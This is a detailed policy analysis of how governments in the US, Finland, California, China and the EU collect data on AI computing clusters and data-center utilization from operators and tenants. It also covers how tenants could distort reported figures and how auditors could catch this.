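The United States once planned to collect data on computing power directly. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, then proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September.

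The rule would have applied to any cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, without sparsity, and whose machines were linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits a second. Companies would also have reported training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. The bureau counted a multiply-add, the basic step in neural network arithmetic, as two operations, as manufacturers do when they state chip speeds.

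The cluster threshold did not specify a numerical precision. It is about 101,000 H100s or 40,000 GB200 GPUs at 16 bits, and half as many of either at 8 bits. Developers already do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, so two companies with identical clusters of 30,000 GB200 GPUs could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith about whether they met the threshold.

The networking test was meant to distinguish a cluster that can train one model from a building full of unrelated servers. H100 clusters commonly give each GPU a connection of 400 gigabits per second, so they would pass. The executive order's interim test set a lower speed, 100 gigabits per second, and required the machines to be in a single data center. The bureau raised the speed and dropped the single-site condition, so capacity in several buildings could have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast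 enough. This would have reduced the advantage of splitting a tenancy among sites. But a landlord couldn't have applied the test, because the tenant owns the network inside the hall and other landlords may own the other buildings.

Companies would have filed by the middle of January, April, July and October, and each notice would have covered plans for the following six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. After filing once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters. The duty would have covered American companies and their foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States.

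The six-month look-ahead was useful because the government would have learned about clusters before they began operating. Facility operators often know about them even earlier, because a hall of this size takes more than six months to build, but they know the planned megawatts and perhaps not the chips.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies filed, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) considered far too low. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, agreed, and both asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only. It also asked whether a company would have to keep reporting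 the same cluster every quarter, which the draft did not make clear.

CCIA and SIIA also asked for a common method of measuring compute and a safer way to file than email. None of the three associations opposed cluster reporting outright or asked who would file for a cluster in someone else's building.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* went further and rejected computing power as a measure of risk, since a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. This objection is stronger against the 10^26 test for models than against the test for clusters, because the government can use a register of clusters to see where large training runs could take place, which is useful even if some of those runs produce harmless models.

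*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. A landlord that suspected it was hosting an undeclared cluster might have used such a channel.

The proposal never took effect. It was still unfinished when AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, recorded it in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau has not issued a final rule. The Defense Production Act provided the legal power to demand the information and also protects the answers from disclosure, so a later president could order a similar collection as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

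A revived rule with the same threshold would cover many more sites. Abilene as a whole has about ten times the threshold amount of computing power. If its eight buildings are alike, each one exceeds the threshold on its own.

### Who would have filed for a colocated cluster

The duty would have fallen on a company "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. At Abilene, Oracle clearly acquired one when it bought the chips. It is less clear whether the duty would have covered Crusoe, the landlord, because the bureau defined "large-scale computing cluster" and "company" but not "possession".

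The word's ordinary meaning mostly excludes the landlord. A lease normally gives the tenant exclusive control of its space, and the tenant still owns the servers. The argument for including the operator is stronger in smaller colocation deals, where the customer has only a license to keep equipment in a shared hall and the operator's technicians handle the machines on request. Even then, the operator can't decide what the equipment computes.

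The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), supports the narrower reading because it describes the duty as one for leading AI developers and cloud providers. That description fits Oracle's role at Abilene but not Crusoe's. "Developing" a cluster could still have covered a construction company that assembled and connected the servers for its customer, and a company in Crusoe's position would have wanted to know before signing whether the duty applied to it.

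Possession can also change when a tenant defaults. A landlord that took over the tenant's servers would clearly possess a cluster and would have had to report it. A lender that repossessed chips it had financed might have had to report them too. These cases would probably be rare, but the months after a default are when a government could lose track of who controls the hardware.

Requiring the server owner to report gets the regulator the best figures for chips and computing power, but it also means that a company hiding a cluster is the only one required to disclose it. A filing from the data center operator would provide a check if it covered things the operator knows firsthand. The operator could report each major tenant's name and contracted megawatts, and the tenant could report its accelerator models and counts, so neither would have to vouch for the other's numbers. If the operator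 reported 80 megawatts for a tenant that claimed only 5,000 H100s, which need about 7 megawatts, the regulator would know to ask about the other 73.

### Finland's register

Finland's government submitted a bill for a national data center register, HE 282/2026, to Parliament on October 29, 2026. The National Emergency Supply Agency would run the register, which would cover planned and existing sites with at least 0.5 megawatts of installed IT power, enough for about 360 H100s. The government's main concern is electricity. Economic Affairs Minister Sakari Puisto said the government needs better information to judge how new data centers will affect the power system and prices, according to Dawn.fi's *Hallitus esittää datakeskusrekisterin perustamista* (2026).

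According to *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026), by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, the operator of a site would file. If the site had no operator yet, the owner would file instead, so the site would still be reported. New projects would have to file within 30 days of signing a grid connection agreement and before construction began. Existing sites would have until June 30, 2027.

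The capacity data would be thorough for the building as a whole. According to Mondaq (2026), under a September draft operators would report both the installed IT demand and the maximum capacity of the grid connection, so they could not report one as the other. They would also report the floor area of the server rooms and a five-year forecast of electricity demand. The forecast would help regulators spot a planned AI campus, since an operator that expects a site to grow from 20 megawatts to 300 has probably signed a large tenant or hopes to.

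The summaries of the bill do not list tenants among the items operators would report. Operators would have to name whoever controls the data center and state its intended use, but a colocation provider could accurately give the use as "colocation." Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026) describes more promising items. Operators would have to list the countries from which anyone performs technical maintenance or remote administration, and any obligation to disclose information to countries outside the EU. If the Finnish agency applied the maintenance question to tenants' servers as well as the building's own systems, the answer could reveal that a tenant's machines were run from abroad, though not who the tenant was. If the agency applied it only to the building, the answer would reveal little about AI.

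Veli-Pekka Kivimäki, an intelligence analyst at Finland's security service, told the broadcaster Yle that a foreign company could escape the authorities' notice by leasing land and building a data center, or by renting space in an existing one. He added that some data centers don't even want to know who their clients are. *Soome kaitsepolitsei hoiatab andmekeskustega seotud julgeolekuohtude eest*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, relays the interview. The register would cover a company that builds a data center, but not one that rents space in it, unless the renter also gained control of the site.

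Enforcement would be light. Hannes Snellman notes that the agency could order an operator to file and back the order with a conditional fine, but could not inspect the premises. The accuracy of an operator's installed IT figure would therefore depend on the records it received from its tenants. The estimated cost is about €10,000 per filer, which is small for a 50-megawatt site but significant for one just over half a megawatt.

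### California's AB 1577

California's threshold of 10 megawatts is twenty times Finland's. An earlier version of AB 1577 excluded only facilities below 500 kilowatts and put the duty on the data center's owner, according to an analysis by the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee. The final law sets the threshold by "electrical capacity" but doesn't specify whether that means IT load or total power (GovBuddy, *AB 1577*, 2026). A building with 8 megawatts of servers and an 11-megawatt grid connection could be inside or outside the law, depending on how the California Energy Commission interprets that term.

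Moving the duty to file from the owner to the operator, the company that oversees daily operations, was an improvement because the operator has the meters, while the owner may be an investment fund with no staff on site. The operator will report the building's maximum load, total energy use and installed IT capacity in kilowatts at least once a year, broken down by month. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) records that the bill's author had wanted monthly reports, which the state Chamber of Commerce opposed as a "highly intrusive reporting regime". Legislators kept most of the detail but reduced how often companies have to file.

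The installed IT figure will be the hardest for a colocation provider to report. If the commission interprets it as the nominal demand of the servers, the provider will have to ask every tenant for an inventory. The law requires the commission to allow for delays in getting information from utilities, energy service providers or intermediaries, but it doesn't mention tenants and gives operators no power to make them provide the information. A provider that can't get the inventories will be tempted to report the hall's rated load instead.

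No item requires tenants' names or any figure by tenant. The law still bars officials from disclosing a specific data center customer's energy use, which makes sense because many large AI sites have only one customer. If a wholesale provider leases a whole 60-megawatt building to one company, the building's monthly peak and installed IT capacity are also the tenant's. The commission will have both figures but will not know which company they belong to. Adding a line to the annual report for the name of any tenant with more than 10 megawatts would identify the company.

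In some buildings the tenant itself will have to file. Developers often lease a "powered shell", a building with a grid connection but no cooling or servers, and the tenant installs the rest and oversees daily operations. The tenant's name will therefore be on the form. The tenant will also know which chips are inside, although AB 1577 does not require it to report them.

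## Measuring utilization

A lease shows how much power a tenant may use. To learn how much the tenant does use, a regulator has to ask for its utilization, a term the industry uses for at least three ratios. A facility operator can divide the power a tenant draws by the power it has reserved. The tenant or a cloud provider can use monitoring software to find the share of time that the chips are busy. Whoever runs the work on the chips can divide the number of operations the chips complete by the number they could complete at peak speed. Engineers call this last ratio model FLOP utilization, or MFU (a FLOP is a floating-point operation).

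Suppose a tenant has reserved 40 megawatts and draws 26 on average. The operator would report 65% utilization. At 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, the estimate used above for Nvidia's GB200, the hall holds about 22,000 GPUs. The tenant's software shows that the GPUs are busy 80% of the time, and they complete 30% of the operations they could perform at peak speed. All three percentages are correct, but they lead to very different estimates of the tenant's computation. The table multiplies each by the 2.9 × 10^26 operations that the GPUs could perform in 60 days at peak speed.

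| Ratio | Who can measure it | Result | Implied operations in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power drawn to power reserved | Facility operator | 65% | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Busy time to total time | Tenant or cloud provider | 80% | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Operations completed to peak operations | Tenant or its customer | 30% | 0.9 × 10^26 |

Only the percentage in the bottom row is right. A regulator who used either of the others would wrongly conclude that the tenant had passed the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

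Busy time and completed operations differ because the usual monitoring tools count a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it, even a small one that leaves most of the circuits unused. Power falls less than work does, because chips waiting for data still draw electricity. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured one GPU that drew about 110 watts while its program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts once the program had ended.

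### From the grid connection to the server

Electricity passes through several devices on its way to a chip, and an operator can measure it at most of them. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) traces the path from the grid connection through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries provide power during an outage, to distribution units and then to the power supplies in the servers. Each stage loses some energy, so readings depend slightly on where the operator takes them.

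*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes power distribution at a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards. Each switchboard supplies about 3 megawatts, mostly to servers but also to cooling equipment. The switchboards feed smaller panels, which supply the racks directly and can each carry up to 197.5 kilowatts.

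A meter at the grid connection or the main switchboard also measures the power used for cooling. Meta's cooling systems used more power in the summer, so a tenant's utilization measured there would appear to rise in July even if its servers did the same work as in January. The panels give a better figure because most of the cooling equipment draws its power upstream of them.

Readings from inside the racks are less reliable. Each rack's power supply measures its own consumption, but Meta found that these readings were consistently too high when it checked them against an oscilloscope and the sensors in the panels. Its engineers now take the 70th percentile of each minute's rack readings, which comes close to the panel figure. If a regulator didn't specify the metering point, two operators with identical tenants could report different figures.

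In a hall with several tenants, the operator needs a meter on each tenant's circuits. Even organizations much smaller than Meta can do this. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) uses readings from a supercomputer center in Ohio that recorded the power at 74 rack distribution units every 30 seconds for six days in March 2026. Where racks have two feeds, the operator must add the draw on both, even though only one counts toward the reserved capacity.

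### What the bills already record

Operators often have to measure tenants' electricity use to bill them. A wholesale tenant typically pays rent plus the cost of the electricity it uses and a share of the cooling. The operator can then calculate its ratio from the invoice and the lease. If the tenant in the example used 18.7 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, dividing by 720 hours gives an average draw of about 26 megawatts.

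Smaller colocation customers often pay a flat monthly price for a circuit of a given size, electricity included. The operator doesn't need to meter their electricity use for billing, but will usually monitor the circuits to prevent overloads. Those readings may be less accurate than a billing meter's, and the operator may not keep them for long. These limitations matter little if the reporting duty covers only tenants with ten megawatts or more.

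The bigger gap is in powered shells, where the tenant may have its own account with the electricity utility. If so, the landlord never receives the bill, and the regulator would have to get the electricity figures from the tenant or the utility.

Cloud providers generally charge for each hour that a customer rents a GPU. Their billing records therefore show how long a customer had the GPUs, but not whether it used them. A provider that rents out whole machines may not be able to run monitoring software on them, since the customer controls the operating system.

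### Measurements from working clusters

Most published measurements come from universities and from companies that own their servers, because they can read all of their own instruments. The results range from 5% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from using different ratios to calculate utilization.

Lei and colleagues recorded the power of 756 Nvidia GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days from February 4, 2026. The GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used running constantly at their rated power. Commercial clusters may be busier, since universities run many short experiments. The researchers looked separately at jobs that lasted at least two hours to reduce the effect of those experiments. GPUs assigned to these longer jobs were computing 61% of the time. They had a program loaded but did almost nothing for another 15%, and had no program loaded for the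 remaining 24%.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied a much larger commercial system of 155,410 GPUs that Alibaba operates in 17 clusters. Alibaba published 185 days of hourly records of how it allocated the GPUs and how busy they were. The records contain no power readings, so Li used chip activity to estimate that the facilities drew about 56 megawatts on average, with a plausible range of 46 to 69. That average was 82% of the estimated power in the highest hour. Li had no lease to compare it with, so the study could not calculate the share of reserved power that the facilities used.

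Almost all of Alibaba's GPUs were allocated, but an allocated chip may be idle. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million job records from the same data. In 52.7% of them, the job never became ready to run, although its machine had enough GPUs. This is a share of jobs, not chip time, so the waste could be smaller if the failed jobs were short. *FlexPipe* (2025) reports GPU utilization of about 17% in an Alibaba cluster that served AI models to users, where customers had subscribed to more than twice as many GPUs as the cluster contained.

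Zhang and Liao also cite a survey of more than 23,000 corporate clusters by the software company Cast AI, which found average GPU utilization of 5%. Cast AI sells tools that reduce wasted computing, so it has an interest in a low number. An academic review cited by Zhang and Liao gives 25% to 50% for production clusters at companies including Alibaba and Microsoft.

Hardware failures and maintenance cause part of the lost time, though probably not the largest part. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, but kept effective training time above 90%. An older cluster at MIT was empty for about a day every two to five weeks in 2021, or 3% to 7% of the time, probably for maintenance, according to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026).

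The share of peak computation is usually the lowest of the three ratios. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 20% over two weeks in large clusters that Nvidia uses internally, below the 35% to 50% that Nvidia considers healthy. Figures were available for only about a fifth of the workloads. Nvidia also studied 608 training jobs from August and September 2025, which averaged 25%. The average was 35% for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 14% for jobs on 5,888.

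Another developer reportedly fell below that range. The Information says xAI achieved about 11% of peak on some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs over several weeks, citing a person who saw the figure in an internal memo.

These results make it hard to estimate computation from power. Nvidia's figures for two sizes of training job differ by a factor of 2.5, even though both come from the same type of chip and the same research group. A regulator with only the operator's 65% figure could calculate an upper limit on the tenant's computation, but would need the tenant's own data for anything more precise.

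A tenant may never use 100% of its reserved power, even if it keeps every chip working. Meta limits its GB200s to 1,020 watts each, although they can draw 1,200, because it gets more total computing from a larger number of slower chips. It also found that uneven placement of racks left 5% to 10% of the available power unused. A site that an operator reports as using 85% of its power could therefore be full.

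### Annual, monthly and hourly figures

The reporting interval can hide as much about utilization as the choice of ratio. Suppose the tenant with 40 megawatts draws 34 megawatts while training a model from March 16 to May 14, and 10 megawatts for the rest of the year.

| What the operator reports | What the regulator receives | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Annual average | 13.9 megawatts, or 35% | The whole training run |
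| Monthly energy | Averages of 22 megawatts in March, 34 in April, 21 in May and 10 in other months | The exact dates, and any short stoppages |
| Hourly profile | 34 megawatts from March 16 to May 14, with any long stoppages | Changes within each hour |

A tenant that drew 13.9 megawatts every day of the year would have the same annual average. An annual figure also hides growth. The estimated load of Alibaba's clusters was 39% higher in the last week of Li's data than in the first, about six months earlier.

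Monthly energy figures fix most of this at almost no cost, since operators usually bill monthly. They can't show a training run that lasted only a few days, but a run that short would need a very large cluster to reach 10^26 operations. California may receive its monthly figures only once a year, long after a run has finished.

A monthly peak, which California also requires, is a weaker measure of utilization than it seems. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training servers peaked within about 3% of their rated power and inference servers within about 21%. One busy hour is enough to set the month's peak, so the figure mainly reflects how much hardware is installed.

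Hourly data are more useful for dating a run or spotting an interruption. They may add little for a large cloud fleet with many users, because the load hardly varies. At Alibaba, the difference between the highest and lowest hour of a day averaged only 6% of demand. Intervals shorter than an hour add a lot of noise. In the MIT cluster, changes in the number of GPUs in use explained only 31% of the variation in power from one five-minute period to the next. The rest came from changes within jobs already running.

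A sensible rule would require operators to report each major tenant's monthly energy use and keep hourly readings for a year or two in case the regulator asks for them. Hourly readings for one tenant come to only 8,760 numbers a year, so they are easy to store.

### How a tenant could distort the figures

A tenant that had secretly re-exported its chips, the practice that worries Malaysia's trade minister, would want to draw more power to raise its measured utilization, while a tenant hiding a training run would want to draw less.

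A tenant can easily raise the figure. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they pause together to exchange data, and the site's power demand drops and rebounds abruptly. Meta prevents these swings by running filler computation on the GPUs during the pauses. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows the training by less than 3%. The tenant in the example could use the same technique on idle chips to draw nearly 18 megawatts without doing useful work. A tenant whose chips had left the building could connect load banks, the large electric heaters that engineers use to test power systems. An inspector would notice these on a visit but could not detect them from the power meter alone.

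Filler might also inflate a measurement of computation. Nvidia's method estimates the share of peak performance by multiplying two readings from the chip, the fraction of time its tensor cores are active and its clock speed relative to the maximum. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is most of the work in AI. If they are active 40% of the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the estimate is 32%. Meta's filler runs on the tensor cores, so this method would presumably count it as real work.

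An auditor could probably detect filler work by checking other activity on the chip. Meta's filler uses only data held in the chip's registers and doesn't touch its main memory, whereas real training constantly moves data through memory and between GPUs. Heavy tensor-core activity with almost no memory or network traffic would be suspicious. A tenant could write filler that also moved data, but this would take more effort.

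Tenants can also report wrong numbers by accident. One Nvidia training job on 288 GPUs reported 54% of peak, while readings from the chips suggested 26%. The training software had used the wrong formula for that type of model, and correcting it lowered the reported figure to 18%. A regulator that accepted such reports unchecked could be wrong by a factor of three. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a secondhand account of The Information's reporting on a personal website, claims that some teams at xAI deliberately padded their usage figures by rerunning finished tests.

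Lowering the power figure is harder, because computation needs electricity. The method that loses the least performance is to cap the chips' power. In Meta's simulations, reducing a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cut its power by a sixth and its performance by only about 5%. Since GPUs account for roughly 70% of a rack's power, the rack would draw about 12% less. An auditor could not treat a cap as evidence of evasion, because companies have good commercial reasons to use one.

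A tenant could also move work to times when nobody is measuring. Li's estimates of how much a data center could help the electricity grid suggest that a busy fleet has little work to move. Alibaba could have cut demand at once by only about 3.6 megawatts, or 6%, by stopping all its low-priority work. Newly submitted jobs that could wait used less than 0.01 megawatts. Shifting work by a few hours might distort a reading taken on one announced day, but it would barely change the monthly total. Moving work to another landlord's building is more effective, and only a regulator that received reports from both landlords could detect it.

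Batteries mostly affect meter readings over short intervals. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack-level system of batteries and filters that spreads millisecond power jumps over thirty seconds or more. Meters upstream of the batteries would no longer show the rapid power swings of a training run, but hourly and monthly energy readings would barely change, since batteries have to recharge. On-site generators are a bigger problem for a regulator that relies on the utility's meter, because their electricity never passes through the grid connection. Meters at the panels that feed the tenant's racks do record it, provided the generators connect upstream of the panels.

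The simplest audit is to check that the operator's figures for tenant power, cooling and losses add up to the supply from the grid and any on-site generators. This would expose a faulty meter or an unreported tenant. Detecting filler requires logs from the tenant's chips, but these logs take up little storage. The monitoring software that Lei and colleagues used recorded power, memory traffic and network activity every second and produced at most 100 megabytes per server per day, or 300 gigabytes a day for a cluster of 3,000 servers. The tenant controls the logs and could alter them, but the altered version would have to match the operator's power readings hour by hour.

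### China's computing centers

China's figures show how far utilization rates can diverge when officials and companies use different definitions. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) cites a commentary in *Study Times*, a publication of the Communist Party's Central Party School, that put the national rack occupancy rate at 71.4% at the end of June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a much lower rate for AI computing in 2025. Chinese centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%, as reported in Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). A research institute at the server maker Inspur puts average use at AI computing centers at about 30%.

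The numbers do not necessarily conflict. Rack occupancy includes any rack that contains equipment, even if no one uses it, and it covers ordinary data centers as well as AI centers. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) describes a center in western China with about a thousand AI chips that had filled less than half of its racks. The servers in those racks were less than 30% utilized, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use.

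The same article lists five meanings of utilization in the Chinese industry: how many racks contain equipment, whether the equipment stays switched on, how heavily the GPUs work, how much of a training run's time is spent on actual training, and whether the computing is used commercially. It criticizes a widely repeated estimate, cited in a JPMorgan report, that up to 80% of China's data centers may be idle, because the estimate mixes ordinary data centers with AI ones.

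Regulators can also learn little about individual tenants from national averages. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no cards in the company's cloud servers were idle, according to Huxiu. He may have meant that customers had rented nearly all of them, which would be compatible with the low GPU utilization measured in one of Alibaba's clusters.

Chinese ministries evidently track rack occupancy. A government plan from July 2024 set a national target of at least 60% by the end of 2025. The ministries have also built systems to monitor computing centers. According to the National Data Administration, the agency responsible for data policy, a national platform monitors 1,129 facilities (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). The platform can direct work to 110,000 petaflops of computing power, about 7% of the country's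 AI capacity at the end of 2025. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026).

It is unclear whether these systems collect utilization from every center, and there is no public sign that they break it down by tenant. A platform that assigns work to spare machines needs data on which machines are free, so the government probably has current data for the centers where it can schedule work. It is unclear whether CAICT counts a card-hour as used whenever a customer has rented the chip or only when the chip is computing.

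Beijing is worried about wasted money rather than undeclared training runs. *Study Times* warned that some centers backed by local governments had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with large AI models, and that these centers might never recover their costs. According to Huxiu, local governments judge these projects by the amount invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing power. If Beijing began judging the projects by utilization, local officials would have a reason to inflate it. Rack occupancy would be the easiest figure to inflate, because a center could fill its racks with cheap servers that nobody used.

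## Europe's attempt to collect tenant data through colocation operators

The European Union has already tried to collect data about tenants' equipment from colocation operators, though its aim was to save energy and water, not to monitor AI developers. The operators had difficulty because their customers own the machines, and they would face the same difficulty in reporting on AI tenants. The scheme therefore tests how much data operators can supply themselves and how tenants react when operators ask them for the rest.

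The reporting duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 EU law. The Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Operators had to file their first reports, covering 2023, by September 15, 2024. Later reports are due each May 15 and cover the previous calendar year. The reports go into a European database, either directly or through a national system.

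### What operators can measure and what their customers hold

The report has four groups of data. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), which represents operators, says in its guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) that they already have all the data for two groups, the site description and the energy and sustainability figures. The other two groups cover the capacity of servers and storage equipment and the volume of data traffic. The guide warns that colocation operators must report this data even though they cannot access it.

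Operators use their own meters to measure total energy where the supply enters the site, and IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies that feed the servers. They must keep a record of their meters and metering points for at least ten years, which would help an auditor. If an operator cannot determine installed IT power from its tenants' inventories, the European Commission lets it report the rated load instead, as long as it states which figure it used. California's energy commission could copy this rule.

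Server capacity is the item closest to computing power. The operator calculates it by adding up the performance ratings of all the servers on a standard benchmark called SERT. The operator doesn't have to run the benchmark on site, because manufacturers declare ratings for their models and it can also look up a value by processor part number. But the operator needs to know the model and configuration of each server, and in a colocation building only the tenants know that. Operators have the same problem with storage capacity, which is the total size of the disks in dedicated storage equipment. For data traffic, operators may use any reasonably reliable source, including customers and telecommunications companies.

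Even a complete answer would have given a regulator little information about AI, because the benchmark rates a server's central processors, not its accelerators. Meta's 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, described earlier, would have appeared in a European report as roughly 41,500 central processors, one for every two GPUs. The Commission's consultants later acknowledged that the indicator may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers.

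### The two-round allowance and the anonymous mechanism

The Commission expected colocation operators to struggle to gather data and gave them extra time. Under Article 3(3), an operator that could not gather enough data to calculate server and storage capacity could report what it had during the first two reporting periods, but had to estimate the share of computer room floor area its figures covered.

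The allowance gave operators limited relief, because they only have to count equipment installed after the regulation took effect on June 6, 2024. The first round covered 2023, so there was nothing to count, as EUDCA points out. The second covered less than seven months of new equipment. The May 2026 round, on data for 2025, was the first to cover a full year after that date and the first without the allowance.

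A colocation operator may estimate the total for a site from data on at least 90% of the installed power of its new servers, a concession with no end date. Suppose three tenants in a building have installed new servers with a power demand of 6, 3 and 1 megawatts. If the 1-megawatt tenant refuses to share its inventory, the operator has data on exactly 90% and can estimate the total. If the 3-megawatt tenant refuses, the operator has data on only 70%. In 2025 it could have reported the partial data and stated the floor area covered. On a plain reading of the text, it could not comply in 2026 without the tenant's cooperation. A wholesale provider whose only tenant refuses has no data from which to estimate.

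Article 3(3) also offers a way to reassure tenants by letting colocation operators gather customers' figures through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", such as a portal that adds up the entries without showing who made them. The regulation does not describe how the mechanism should work. EUDCA notes two weaknesses: operators do not have to set one up, and customers do not have to use it.

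The guide does not mention that if operators cannot see which tenants have answered, they cannot follow up with the rest. Anonymity also offers little protection in a building with a few large customers, because an operator that sees entries for 6, 3 and 1 megawatts can match them to its leases. It suits buildings with hundreds of small tenants, which are the least relevant to frontier AI.

It is unclear how colocation operators coped with the May 2026 reporting round. That month, the European Commission's page on data centers linked to a dashboard of aggregate figures but mentioned an analysis only of the 2024 round. Outsiders will find it hard to check the tenant data in any round, because the aggregate figures that the regulation makes public cover the number and size of data centers, installed power, energy, water and four efficiency ratios, but not server capacity, storage or traffic.

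### Results of the first round

The consultancy EY and two research institutes analyzed the first round of reporting for the Commission. By June 20, 2025, nine months after the deadline, the database held reports from 770 data centers, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). That is 35% of the consultants' estimate of 2,199 data centers in the EU.

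The share of sites that met a legal duty to report could be higher or lower than 35%. About 100 of the 770 reporting sites were smaller than 500 kilowatts. Some of those had to report because Germany sets its threshold at 300 kilowatts, and others volunteered. The estimate of 2,199 sites relies heavily on Data Center Map, an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and the consultants could not determine how many of its entries were above the threshold.

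Participation varied widely between countries. Germany supplied 335 reports, 73% of its estimated total, and France supplied 133, or 50%. Ireland, one of Europe's main data center hubs, supplied 18 out of an estimated 123, and Sweden 7 out of 103. Six countries contributed no usable data, including Estonia, which sent ranges instead of exact figures.

Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centers that reported, enterprise sites 29% and co-hosting sites 16%. The operators who filed mostly completed the items they could read from their own meters and plans. The table shows the share of entries the consultants counted as valid, meaning neither blank nor an impossible zero.

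| Item | Who has the figure in a colocation building | Valid entries |
|---|---|---|
| Computer room floor area | Operator | 98.8% |
| Total energy | Operator | 96.9% |
| IT energy | Operator | 96.3% |
| Installed IT power | Tenants, though the operator may report rated load | 93.9% |
| Water | Operator | 90.6% |
| Average temperature of waste heat | Operator | 73.2% |
| Server and storage capacity | Tenants | Not assessed |
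| Data traffic | Tenants and telecommunications companies | Not assessed |

The consultants left out the last two rows because they chose only items that they needed for the efficiency ratios and that raised no privacy concerns. Their assessment therefore does not measure how much data colocation operators obtained from tenants.

Valid entries could still be wrong, so the consultants tested four ratios for plausibility. Overall, 76.8% of data centers passed. The lowest pass rate, 68.7%, was for full-load hours, the number of hours a site would have to run at full power to use as much energy as it reported. Some sites exceeded 8,760 hours, which is impossible because that is the number of hours in a year, and others came in below 50. Full-load hours divided by 8,760 is a utilization rate for the whole building, so these results matter for a duty to report utilization.

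The average installed IT power was 17,075 kilowatts, but the median was 1,287. At that average, the roughly 720 sites with valid entries would have had a combined capacity of about 12.3 gigawatts. The whole EU had 12 gigawatts in 2025, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report on the Commission's later rules. A few operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts, so the medians are more believable. Dividing the median IT energy by the median installed power gives about 4,200 full-load hours, or 48% utilization.

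These are ordinary mistakes, and software could catch most of them during data entry. The database had no automatic checks in the first round. The consultants recommended adding them, along with warnings for figures outside the expected range.

### Why some tenants refused

Operators say they can only report what their clients choose to tell them, and the consultants accepted this as one reason for the missing data. The consultants added that service agreements and confidentiality clauses often stop an operator from passing on a client's information without the client's consent.

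The best account of the tenants' behavior comes from Uptime Institute, which certifies and researches data centers. According to Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, several of the largest cloud companies refused to report to the database or give their data to their colocation operators. They also told operators not to report on any building where one of these companies was the only tenant.

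That instruction covered much more than data about the servers. In a building with one tenant, the landlord still has the electricity and water meters and could have filled in most of the form. The tenant objected because the building's energy use is also the tenant's. Lack of access cannot explain this refusal, and AI tenants would object to a duty to report their utilization for the same reason.

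Tenants gave confidentiality as the reason. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures secret, and the Commission repeated in February 2025 that the database was secure. But the Netherlands had passed a law to publish the reports and had posted all of its 2024 forms online, and operators feared that other countries would do the same.

Of the 85 Dutch data centers in the Commission's analysis, 31 (36%) have no size category, compared with 6% in all the other countries combined. The consultants attribute the missing categories to missing data on installed power. Companies may have left that field blank because they expected the public to read it, although a difference in the Dutch form could also explain the gap.

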